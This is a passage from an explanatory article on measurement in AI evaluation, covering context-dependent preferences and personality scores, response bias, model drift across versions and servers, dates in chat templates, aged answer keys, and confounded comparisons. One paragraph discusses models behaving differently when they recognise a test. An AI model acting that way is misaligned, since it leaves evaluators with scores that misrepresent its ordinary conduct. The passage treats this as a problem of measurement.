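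This ratio of utilities also differs from the exchange rate that made the earlier study famous. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get that figure, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives and looked for numbers with equal utility. A 2.47-fold change in a ratio of utilities would mean a 2.47-fold change in the number of lives only if utility rose in proportion to that number. In their data, utility rose with the logarithm of the number, so the corresponding change in lives could be much larger or smaller.

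### Why the shifts are not noise

If the differences between contexts were ordinary variation between runs, they would shrink as the evaluator repeated the test. Trhlik and colleagues repeated every country comparison 20 times in each order and used a significance test to check whether the remaining differences were larger than such variation would produce. In latent state-trait theory's terms, the contexts put the model in different latent states.

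The researchers also compared context with two common sources of noise, prompt paraphrasing and temperature, using Llama-3.3-70B. Changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), compared with 3 of 30 (10%) for paraphrasing the prompt and 8 of 150 (5%) for changing the temperature. These percentages show how often an effect was detectable, not how large it was, and the paraphrasing figure is based on few comparisons. The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce, and the context result is far above that.

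The direction of the shifts was also consistent across models. When writing a vlog, all five models favoured countries of the Global South more than they did on average across the contexts. All five shifted towards the Global North when asked the neutral question. If the directions were random, all five models would shift the same way in a given context only one time in 16.

This shared shift cancels out when an evaluator compares two models in the same context, but not when the evaluator measures how biased one model is. An audit that used only neutral questions would overstate how favourable each of these models is to the North on average, so the neutral question can't serve as a midpoint.

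Other shifts do change how models compare. In an exploratory test, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the five contexts, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. No ranking of the models was the same in every context. The reported Kendall's W of 0.66, a measure of agreement, corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of contexts. But the models' scores were so close that small shifts were enough to reorder them.

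The two utility studies are compatible, even though one found stable preferences and the other unstable ones. In the earlier study, the software logs were unrelated to the choice that followed. In the later study, the choice was part of the task, and a writer might well pick different examples for newspaper readers than for vlog followers. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the context changed the models' preferences or their predictions of what the user wanted.

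### Personality in imagined settings

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use more direct prompts. They tell a model that it is in one of six locations, such as a busy social venue, or that it has been through one of six life events, such as losing a job. They gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks before and after introducing each condition, which produced 39,240 personality records.

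Under neutral conditions, five repeated tests of each system gave nearly identical scores, but the scores changed with the imagined location. On scales that run up to 60, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as much as 10 points higher in openness and extraversion, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 7 points higher in an imagined bar. Yu and colleagues compare these changes with human data and conclude that the models change less than people do. That comparison is hard to interpret because the models' coefficients are all below 0.1, so they are presumably on a different scale from the shifts of several points.

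The results for agents show the scaffold's influence. CAMEL and AutoGen, the two agent frameworks, both ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini by itself, its conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points in the locations where it fell. In CAMEL the score fell by about 4 to 6 points, and in AutoGen by nearly 20 in several locations. The model was nominally the same each time, so a 20-point drop describes GPT-4o-mini running in AutoGen and would poorly represent the model's own personality.

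The nearly identical neutral scores seem to conflict with the results in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025). Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave more than 20 models two personality questionnaires, with the questions in 250 different orders, at a temperature of zero. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, the answers had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Adapting the questions to language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more stable.

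The results conflict partly because they use different measures. Tosato and colleagues report the variation in answers to single questions, while the neutral scores in PTCBENCH are totals for whole traits. In one of the questionnaires Tosato and colleagues used, a trait score averages the answers to about nine questions. If the answers varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 for each answer would become 0.1 for the trait score. Answers from one conversation may not be independent, so the trait score's standard deviation could be higher. PTCBENCH's five neutral tests also could not detect sensitivity to conditions that were the same in all five.

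The order of the questions matters because the model's earlier answers remain in the conversation, so reordering changes a question's context without changing its wording. In a separate test with paraphrased questions, keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in 19 smaller models and less variable in four larger ones. Asking models to reason before answering usually increased the variation, which Tosato and colleagues attribute to models giving different justifications on different runs.

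### Variation that belongs to the model but not to the trait

Even if models still differ after an evaluator averages over many contexts, the differences might have little to do with personality. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models with 29 scales and tasks measuring personality and attitudes to risk. They wanted to separate traits from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the response scale regardless of the question.

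Many questionnaires make this possible by asking about a trait in both directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who simply prefers high numbers will agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, the two parts are:

trait = 3 + (average on forward items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on forward items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

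A person who averages 4.5 on items about worrying and 1.7 on items about staying calm has a trait estimate of 4.4 and a bias of 0.1, so this person is anxious and is responding to the content of the items. A model that averages 4.5 and 4.1 on the same items has a trait estimate of 3.2 and a bias of 1.3. If the questionnaire had contained only the items about worrying, the two would have looked equally neurotic.

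Across respondents, the correlation between the two averages shows which part dominates. It is negative if people mostly differ in the trait and positive if they mostly differ in bias. Under the study's assumptions, the share of the variance due to bias is:

bias share = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

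Meyer and colleagues found that the bias's direction and size were stable within a model, especially across questionnaires of the same type, so it isn't noise either. An evaluator who used only items about worrying could therefore get a high generalizability coefficient for models. The scores would reliably distinguish one model from another, but they would be mislabeled, because they would mostly measure a preference for one end of the scale. A conventional reliability coefficient reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments where nearly all the items pointed the same way, whereas the items' average correlation with one another was close to zero on balanced instruments.

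Most of the 56 models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five of them gave the same answer to every personality question. The ten commercial models had less bias, averaging 0.23 on the study's summary measure, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average human profile. The estimate of 81% to 90% therefore applies to this collection of models and may be too high for today's strongest ones. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", also make little sense for a language model.

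These results don't undermine the high coefficients that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for their main questionnaire. Both studies used the same 300-item inventory, which has nearly as many reversed items as forward ones, so a general preference for high numbers would lower its reliability. Prompted profiles can thus differ clearly on a trait while the models' default answers differ mostly in bias. The pairwise studies similarly guard against bias by showing each pair in both orders, which reveals whether a model tends to choose the letter A.

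### A weak trait, a profile or a character

A measured value that changes with context may reflect a weak trait. The model's average level of the attribute would differ slightly from other models', and particular tasks would shift the score by much more. An evaluator could find this average by sampling enough contexts. The default personality scores fit this reading best, since the models in the 56-model study cluster near the midpoint of every trait once bias is removed.

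The changes may instead form a stable if-then profile, like those Mischel and Shoda found in children at a summer camp. One model might favour rich countries in news articles and poor ones in vlogs, and another might do the reverse. If each model's pattern recurs in new articles and vlogs, it is a lasting attribute of that model. The consistent shifts over 20 repetitions are some evidence for such profiles. But each context in that experiment was a single kind of task with little variation in content, so the vlog result may not hold for vlogs in general.

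On a third reading, the attribute belongs to the character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce almost identical or almost unrelated values, depending on whom the model is imitating. Characters can also differ in stability. Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied less than usual when models played a Buddhist monk, and more when they played a person with schizophrenia.

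A model told to answer as a politician unsurprisingly does so, but it is harder to tell whether a model also takes on a character when nobody assigns one. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because a task, unlike a persona, doesn't tell the model who to be, but they note that a vlog script makes the model speak as the user who will deliver it. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user. The shared shift towards the Global South in vlogs could have occurred because all five models had learned similar ideas about what vloggers say, or because vlogs call for less conventional examples.

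An evaluator could separate the readings by testing several models on several tasks of each kind, and by assigning the same set of characters in every task:

| Reading | When the evaluator tries new tasks of the same kind | When different models play the same character |
|---|---|---|
| Weak trait | a model's shift mostly fails to recur, but its small average difference from other models remains | the small average difference between models remains |
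| If-then profile | a model's shift recurs | each model keeps its own pattern across contexts |
| Character | the shift recurs if the task calls for the same character | the models mostly agree |

The readings can overlap, because a tendency to play a vlogger whenever someone asks for a vlog is both an if-then profile and a property of the weights. The choice of character when nothing in the prompt indicates one is also a property of the weights. Harry and Feng's study of simulated Reddit users suggests that an assigned character can account for most of the variation in personality scores, but it used only one model. Showing that the character matters more than the model would require testing several characters on several models.

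The newspaper can test the chatbot on news articles without waiting for this experiment, and use the result whichever reading is right. The distinction matters when someone has to predict behaviour in an untested context. If the model had a weak trait, an evaluator could make a modest prediction from its average. If it had a profile, the evaluator could predict almost nothing unless the new context resembled a tested one. If it adopted a character, the evaluator could make a good prediction only by knowing which character it would adopt.

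### The test as a context

A test is also a setting in which a model acts. Tosato and colleagues began their prompts by telling the model that it was "participating in a psychological evaluation", and even without that announcement, a long series of forced choices looks unlike most ordinary requests. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, its score describes how it behaves during tests, and more questions or runs won't correct this. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have adjusted their answers, though they suggest that a consistent false impression would be hard to maintain over hundreds of reorderings. Noël's results on framing show that it is difficult even to measure whether a model recognises a test. Claims about ordinary use therefore need some evidence from ordinary use, such as a sample of real conversations scored by the same rules as the test.

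## The model at a time: versions, endpoints and dates

Evaluators sometimes repeat a test months later to find out whether a model has changed. A different score has at least five possible causes: the provider put new weights behind the same name, the provider is running the old weights differently, the text around the questions changed, the questions or answer key changed, or the scores differ by chance. All five look alike on a chart of scores over time. If "model" means one fixed set of weights, only the first is a change of model.

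### New weights under an old name

The best-known case, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. With 1,000 questions, changes that large can't be due to chance.

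The models were prompted to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version's responses averaged four characters because it usually answered only "No". It called almost every number composite (not prime), which is enough to score about 50% on a balanced test. The published breakdown of its answers implies that it got about 2% of the primes right and nearly 100% of the composites, so its score would have been very different with a different mix of numbers.

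GPT-3.5's improvement also had a lot to do with whether it answered before or after reasoning. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, and the scoring counted the "No" even if the reasoning reached the correct conclusion. In June it mostly reasoned first.

GPT-4's accuracy therefore fell largely because what it typically did had changed. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0% between the two versions. Some other prompt might have got the June version to reason, so the study can't show how much ability the new weights had lost. But a customer who switched versions and kept the same prompt would have got much worse answers.

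A longer record comes from materials science. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave GPT models the same task, predicting a compound's bandgap from its chemical formula, at several dates over 18 months. The bandgap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured in electronvolts (eV). The study reports each model's average error and how far the error on any one date differed from that average. The last column converts the percentages into eV.

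| Model | Average error | Largest deviation | Largest deviation in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 eV | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% | 0.46 |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to OpenAI's change to the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024. For the other models, they mention both hidden updates and randomness but don't separate the two. The largest deviation also tends to grow with the number of test dates, even if the model hasn't changed. The record is good evidence of one sudden change in GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence that the other three models drifted.

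### The same weights on faulty servers

A provider can also change a model's answers without touching its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three software faults that worsened the answers of some Claude models in August and early September of that year. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third made the software that picks the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

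The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic writes that its own evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A benchmark could miss such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even if it affects 16%, the score falls by only 3.2 points. A single run of a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an evaluator could easily attribute either drop to chance.

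The fault affected some users much more than these averages suggest. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An evaluator who sent all the questions in one session might have missed the fault or seen it in almost every answer. Repeating the questions in that session would not have shown which had happened, because they would probably have reached the same server again.

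How often the fault occurred also depended on where customers bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 16% of requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The decline was a true and important finding about the service that Anthropic was selling at the end of August, but it was measurement error for a claim about Sonnet 4's weights.

### A date in the prompt

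Unintended changes in context are harder to notice. Many open models come with a chat template, which is code that puts a conversation into the format the model was trained on. Templates from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and others insert a date, usually the current one, into hidden text above the user's message. An evaluator who runs the same test on two different days may therefore be sending two different prompts.

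Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the effect with six models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The software always chose the most probable token, and when the researchers kept the date fixed, repeated runs gave exactly the same text. Any difference between two dates therefore came from the date. The table gives the share of questions on which a model switched between a right and a wrong answer, for the median combination of model and benchmark:

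| What changed | Questions that switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Batch size, from 32 to 8 | 4.2% |
| The date, by one day | 4.3% |
| The date, between two random days in 2024–2026 | 6.6% |
| The date, between the two most different days tested | 12.0% |

The 12.0% is close to a worst case for realistic dates, because the researchers screened all 1,096 days in the three years for those that most affected each model's output, then took the pair with the most switches. Each combination had only 96 test questions, so 12% is eleven or twelve questions.

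The overall scores changed much less, because a model usually got about as many new questions right as it got newly wrong. Between random dates, the median change in accuracy was 2.3 points. SmolLM3, a small open model, switched between right and wrong answers on 20.5% of the problems in a coding benchmark, while its score changed by 3.5 points. One exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which scored 49.0% on an instruction-following test with one date and 72.9% with another.

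A date in the prompt makes it hard to treat the occasion as a separate facet. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1 March and again on 1 June, and it now fails ten questions it used to pass. The weights, the servers and the evaluator's saved files are the same. The failures are caused by the new date in the prompt, though they look like an effect of time. The evaluator could have typed either date on either day, and running the test in June with the March date would bring the old answers back.

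Few evaluators could do this for results they have already published. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. They also checked 16 published papers that used models with such templates, and found that 13 reported the type of GPU but none reported the date in the prompt.

They advise fixing the date, recording it and reporting it. This makes the score repeatable but, as with any fixed facet, narrows the claim it can support. A score obtained with 1 March in every prompt describes the model's answers to prompts dated 1 March. Varying the date at random from question to question, as with prompt formats, would better support a claim about the model's performance in mathematics generally, and it requires no extra requests.

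When a product inserts today's date, day-to-day variation is part of how that product performs, and a customer who needs the same answer every day may prefer a model that varies less. Of the six models, SmolLM3 switched on an average of 15.9% of questions between two random dates, while a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral switched on 2.7%.

### Answer keys that age

The world can also change while the model and its prompt stay the same. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, lists China as the answer to a question about the world's most populous country. The correct answer is now India, but the benchmark marks that answer wrong.

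Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge for outdated answers. They selected the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change, and found the current answers with an automated web search. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

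Human checkers judged about 90% of a sample of the search's answers to be accurate, so some of the mismatches are search errors, not outdated facts. The highest mismatch rate, 64%, is particularly doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two unrelated lists of yes-or-no answers would disagree only about half the time, so outdated facts alone are unlikely to explain it.

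If a model with frozen weights keeps giving the same answers, its score under an old answer key stays the same but becomes a less valid measure of what the model knows about the present. Correcting the key then changes the score, even though the model's answers are the same. An old key can also distort comparisons by rewarding a model with outdated knowledge over one with current knowledge.

BoolQ also supplies a short passage with each question, and these passages go out of date too. Without the passages, the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, matched current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the answer key. With the passages, its answers matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. The passages and the key were both out of date, so the errors in one partly hid the errors in the other.

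Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score depends on the period the questions come from. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by the date of their source and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. As the sources became more recent, both models did worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites and better at answering questions about the news. Each model's weights stayed the same, so these trends come from the tasks and how well each model handles them.

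This matters for benchmarks that regularly replace old questions with new ones, because a fixed model can appear to get worse when the newer questions are harder for it. It also affects how well an old score predicts future performance. In a larger test with 19 open models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues predicted each year's accuracy from earlier results. Using only the most recent year reduced the average error by about a third compared with averaging all the earlier years. An evaluator who wants to predict a model's performance on next year's documents should therefore give recent questions more weight, even though relying on fewer questions increases sampling error.

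### Chance over seven weeks

In a small study, ordinary run-to-run noise can easily look like drift. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked two AI tools to judge how much thinking twelve school mathematics tasks demand of pupils, then repeated the test seven weeks later with the same prompts. Google's Gemini, which had moved from version 2.5 Flash to version 3 Flash between the tests, was right on 7 of the 12 tasks (58%) both times. But its answers changed from right to wrong on three tasks and from wrong to right on three others.

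Fox and colleagues interpret this as invisible drift, in which the average stays the same while the behaviour changes. They are right that an unchanged average can conceal many changes, as the dated prompts also showed. But each tool classified each task only once on each occasion. Imagine a tool that never changes and has a 58% chance of being right on every task, every time. The number of tasks on which its two results differ would average:

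12 × 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 5.8

Gemini's results differed on six. The new version may well have behaved differently, but these results don't show it.

The other tool, Coteach, is made for teachers and runs on Anthropic's Claude. Its score fell from 75% to 50%, or from nine tasks to six. It lost four tasks it had previously got right, so it must have gained one. If an unchanged tool is equally likely to gain or lose a task, five changes will split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time, so the 25-percentage-point drop is weak evidence of a decline. Running every task five or ten times on both dates would have shown much more reliably how much the tools had changed.

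### Reliability and stability

Psychologists and sociologists have long had a similar problem. If people take a test twice and their scores correlate at only 0.72, researchers can't tell from those two occasions whether the test is unreliable or the people changed by different amounts.

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third occasion can separate the two, given some assumptions. Let ρ be the test's reliability, the same on all three occasions, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the stabilities, meaning the correlations between true scores on neighbouring occasions. The observed correlations are then:

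r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Measurement error lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the occasions are. Real change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third occasions more. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose an evaluator tests fifty AI services in January, April and July. Scores from consecutive rounds correlate at 0.72, and scores from January and July correlate at 0.648. The test's reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.80, and the stability over each three-month interval is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. An evaluator with only the January and April results might have mistaken 0.72 for the test's reliability and attributed all the disagreement between the two rounds to the benchmark.

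Stability in this sense concerns only the ranking. If every service improves by five points, the correlations stay the same. *On the Stability of Psychological Measures* (Saunders, 1954) distinguished three signs of instability: changes in the average, the spread and the ranking. Heise's method detects only the third, and it needs many objects, so it can't show whether a single endpoint has drifted.

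The method also assumes that errors on different occasions are unrelated and that each true score depends on the past only through the one before it. AI services can easily violate the second assumption. Suppose some of the fifty services had faulty servers in April, and all of them had returned to their January performance by July. If the true reliability is 0.80 and the faults lowered the correlation between April's true scores and those of the other two months to 0.80, then r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.64 and r₁₃ is 0.80. The estimated reliability is then only 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.51, because the formula treats a real but temporary change as measurement error.

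Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, found this kind of problem in real data. They used the Science Citation Index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. A four-year version of Heise's model fitted the counts very well and gave them a reliability of about 0.64. That would mean over a third of the variance came from counting errors, which seemed far too much for an index of publications.

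They then added a second count for one year, from *Chemical Abstracts*, and tried a model in which the number of articles a chemist publishes in a year depends on both a fairly stable propensity to publish and temporary circumstances. Under this model, the reliability of the same counts depended on what they were used to measure. It was about 0.94 for the number of articles a chemist had published that year and about 0.64 for the chemist's propensity to publish.

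Statistics alone could not justify this interpretation. A rival model, in which the two indexes had related errors, fitted the data exactly as well. Hargens and colleagues rejected it because they could think of no reason for the errors to be related. A later paper, *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, warns that estimates from three occasions can vary widely from sample to sample, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly.

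### Testing an archived model

Evaluators of AI models can often avoid these assumptions. If they have saved the weights of a model they tested in March, they can run the June test on both that model and its successor, whereas a psychologist can't retest a person as they were three months earlier.

Suppose the old weights scored 70% in March. In June, the evaluator runs the old and new weights under the same conditions, and the old ones score 66% and the new ones 73%. Leaving chance aside, the new weights are seven points better under June's conditions. Comparing their score with the old weights' March score would show an improvement of only three points, because something other than the weights lowered the old model's score by four points between March and June. The evaluator can look for the cause in the software, the date in the prompt or the answer key.

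Archived weights also make reliability easier to estimate. An evaluator can run them many times under fixed conditions to measure how much the scores vary by chance, without fifty models or a theory of how models change.

All this requires access to the weights. A dated version of a closed service becomes unavailable when the provider retires it, and the date in its name doesn't guarantee that the servers run it correctly. This is why Venugopal and colleagues suggest open models with frozen weights for scientific work that needs consistent predictions for years, even though running them takes more computing power.

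### When a changed model is still the same

Whether a model has changed or someone has replaced it depends on what counts as one model. There are at least four candidates:

| Object of measurement | How old and new weights are related | A difference between their scores is |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | they are two objects | a difference between objects |
| Product name | they are one object at two times | a change in the object |
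| Release line | they are two members of one line | variation within the line |
| Training recipe | they are two results of one recipe | error, if only random details of the training differ |

The checkpoint, or saved set of weights, is the strictest choice. It can't drift, because any change to the weights produces another checkpoint. Providers sometimes round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which changes them without further training. Someone comparing training methods may treat the rounded version as the same model, but it needs its own test before anyone relies on it.

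A customer usually buys access to whatever model the provider serves under a product name. If a score describes "GPT-4o as OpenAI provides it", then the jump in November 2024 was a change in that product, much as therapy may change a person. A claim about the product therefore needs a date, as do claims about the "person at a time" in the revised theory of states and traits.

A release line is a series of models under one brand, such as Qwen or Gemma. Trustworthiness scores can change from one model in a line to the next, although buyers sometimes assume that a new model is about as trustworthy as the last. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from each of four open lines, using 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.00 points from one model to the next, compared with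 2.22 points in a simulation where only chance separated the models. The later model scored lower in 47.5% of the comparisons.

The average change in published scores differed widely between the lines: 3.7 points for Mistral, 8.3 for Gemma, 8.6 for Yi and 11.3 for Qwen. An old score was therefore a much better guide to the next Mistral model than to the next Qwen model, although four lines are too few to draw conclusions about open models in general.

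The passage of time doesn't explain these changes. The second and third Yi models came out at the same time and differ mainly in size (6 and 9 billion parameters), yet their scores differ by 8.9 points on average, more than the overall mean. The Gemma models also grew from one generation to the next, though Fan and colleagues found a similar average when they left out the steps where size changed. No model had more than 12 billion parameters, and four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The researchers don't claim that their figures apply to larger or commercial models. They recommend attaching a trust score to a particular checkpoint and evaluation date, and testing again after each major release.

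When researchers ask which data or method produces better models, they are evaluating a training recipe, and each checkpoint is only one sample of what that recipe can produce. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models with one billion parameters that differed only in their random starting weights, and ten more that differed only in the order of the training data. They also tested checkpoints saved during a single training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points.

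That range is noise if the claim is about the recipe. If recipe A beats recipe B by one point on this benchmark, stopping the training a little earlier might have reversed the result. But a company that deploys one of the 30 checkpoints gets only that checkpoint, so any real difference between it and the others affects what the company gets.

Heineman and colleagues use this noise to judge benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and worst models by the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints, with both expressed as shares of the average score. For each benchmark, they checked how often ranking 25 training datasets by small models' scores gave the same order as ranking them by the scores of models with a billion parameters. The orders matched more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio, and the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks. Averaging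 scores over several late checkpoints also made predictions from small models more accurate. An evaluator who cares only about the final checkpoint shouldn't average, because the earlier checkpoints are different objects.

Regulators also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, anything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, including an update, leaves it the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change is significant. As a rough test, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

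These rules determine who has legal duties, but they are a poor guide to whether an old score still holds. A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, and it takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Under the guidelines, the retrained model could still count as the same model, but its old safety score would no longer describe it.

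## Assigning the difference between two scores

Suppose a team gives a model 200 programming tasks in March, using scaffold X, and the model solves 62% of them. In June the team sends the same tasks to the same endpoint with the same prompt, but uses scaffold Y, and the score is 71%. The team can't tell from these two scores whether the model has improved, or whether the new scaffold was worth the money.

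Two conditions changed between the tests, so the nine points are a sum:

9 = effect of the scaffold + effect of the date + interaction

The effect of the scaffold is how much the score would have changed in March if the team had used Y instead of X. The effect of the date is how much the score would have changed by June if the team had kept X, whether because of new weights, different servers or something else. The interaction is the rest of the difference between the two scores. The team knows only the sum of these three effects, so it can't calculate each one separately.

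### Filling in the missing scores

The team never ran scaffold Y in March or scaffold X in June. Those tests might have turned out in either of these ways:

| Test | If the scaffold did most of the work | If the gain needed both changes |
|---|---|---|
| March, scaffold X (observed) | 62% | 62% |
| March, scaffold Y (missing) | 70% | 62% |
| June, scaffold X (missing) | 63% | 62% |
| June, scaffold Y (observed) | 71% | 71% |

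In the middle column, scaffold Y adds eight points in both months. With either scaffold, the score rises one point from the earlier month to the later one, so the money was well spent and the model hardly changed.

In the right-hand column, switching from X to Y doesn't change the score in March, and moving from March to June doesn't change the score with X. The score rises only when both change, so the whole gain is an interaction (71 − 62 − 62 + 62 = 9). This could happen if the provider trained the June weights to use a kind of tool that only Y offers.

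Averages are misleading when the gain needs both changes. The scaffold adds nothing in March and nine points in June, an average of 4.5, and the average effect of the date is also 4.5. Crediting each change with 4.5 points gives the right total, but neither change added 4.5 points in any actual comparison.

The missing scores could also be 58% for Y in March and 75% for X in June. In that case, the new scaffold lowers the score by four points in both months. The two published scores would be unchanged.

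### How much could be chance

The standard error of a score p on N tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 3.4 points for the 62% and 3.2 points for the 71%. If the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.4² + 3.2²) = 4.7 points. The 9-point gain would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 18.2 points.

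But the team used the same tasks both times, so it can pair the results by task, as Wang recommends, and much of the question noise cancels out. The error then depends on how many tasks changed their result. If the model gained b tasks and lost c, the standard error of the difference is:

√((b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²) / √N

The model solved 124 tasks in March and 142 in June, so it gained 18 more than it lost. The two percentages don't show how many it gained and lost in total, and that makes a large difference:

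| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Standard error | Size of the nine-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 36 | 4.7 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| 30 | 12 | 3.2 points | 2.8 standard errors |
| 18 | 0 | 2.0 points | 4.4 standard errors |

The top row is roughly what the team would see if success on a task in March did not help predict success on it in June. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is close to that of a single score. Here that would be about 3.4 points, so the gain would be 2.6 standard errors. The team can check this only if it kept the result for every task.

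Averaging can make a paired comparison even more precise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, while pairing the results by problem showed a gap of 1.7 standard errors. When Wang also averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap rose to 3.5 standard errors.

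A smaller standard error makes it more certain that the June system is better than the March system on tasks like these. It doesn't help the team assign the gain, because their two lists of results would be the same whatever the missing scores were.

Even with all four scores, the team might not be able to detect an interaction. The estimate of the interaction combines the errors in all four scores, so its standard error is about 6.7 points if the scores are unrelated. A nine-point interaction would be 1.3 standard errors from zero. The standard error of the scaffold's average effect is half as large, about 3.3 points. Pairing by task would usually reduce both standard errors, but the team should still plan on more tasks or runs to detect an interaction than to detect the scaffold's average effect.

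### If the provider has withdrawn the March version

If the March version is no longer available, the team can still run the June version with scaffold X. If it scores 62%, the team can claim that the June version scores nine points higher with Y than with X, and that the score with X was the same in March and June.

It still doesn't show how much Y would have added in March. If Y would have added nothing, the gain needed both changes, but if it would have added nine points, the scaffold explains the whole gain. The difference doesn't matter to someone choosing a scaffold in June, but it does to someone trying to work out how much of this year's progress came from better models.

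The team could run both scaffolds with a stand-in, such as an open model whose weights it has kept. If Y adds nine points there too, Y may be a better scaffold in general. But applying that figure to the withdrawn version assumes that both models benefit equally from Y, and agent leaderboard results give little reason to assume this.

The team can also regrade its saved March responses with the June grading program, which would show whether a change in grading contributed to the nine-point difference.

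If the team has also lost scaffold X, it can still say that its complete June system solved more of these tasks than its complete March system did.

### Confounding and hidden facets

Statisticians call the March–June problem confounding. Two conditions changed together, so the team can't separate their effects. If the team had also changed its prompt, it would have eight combinations to test instead of four.

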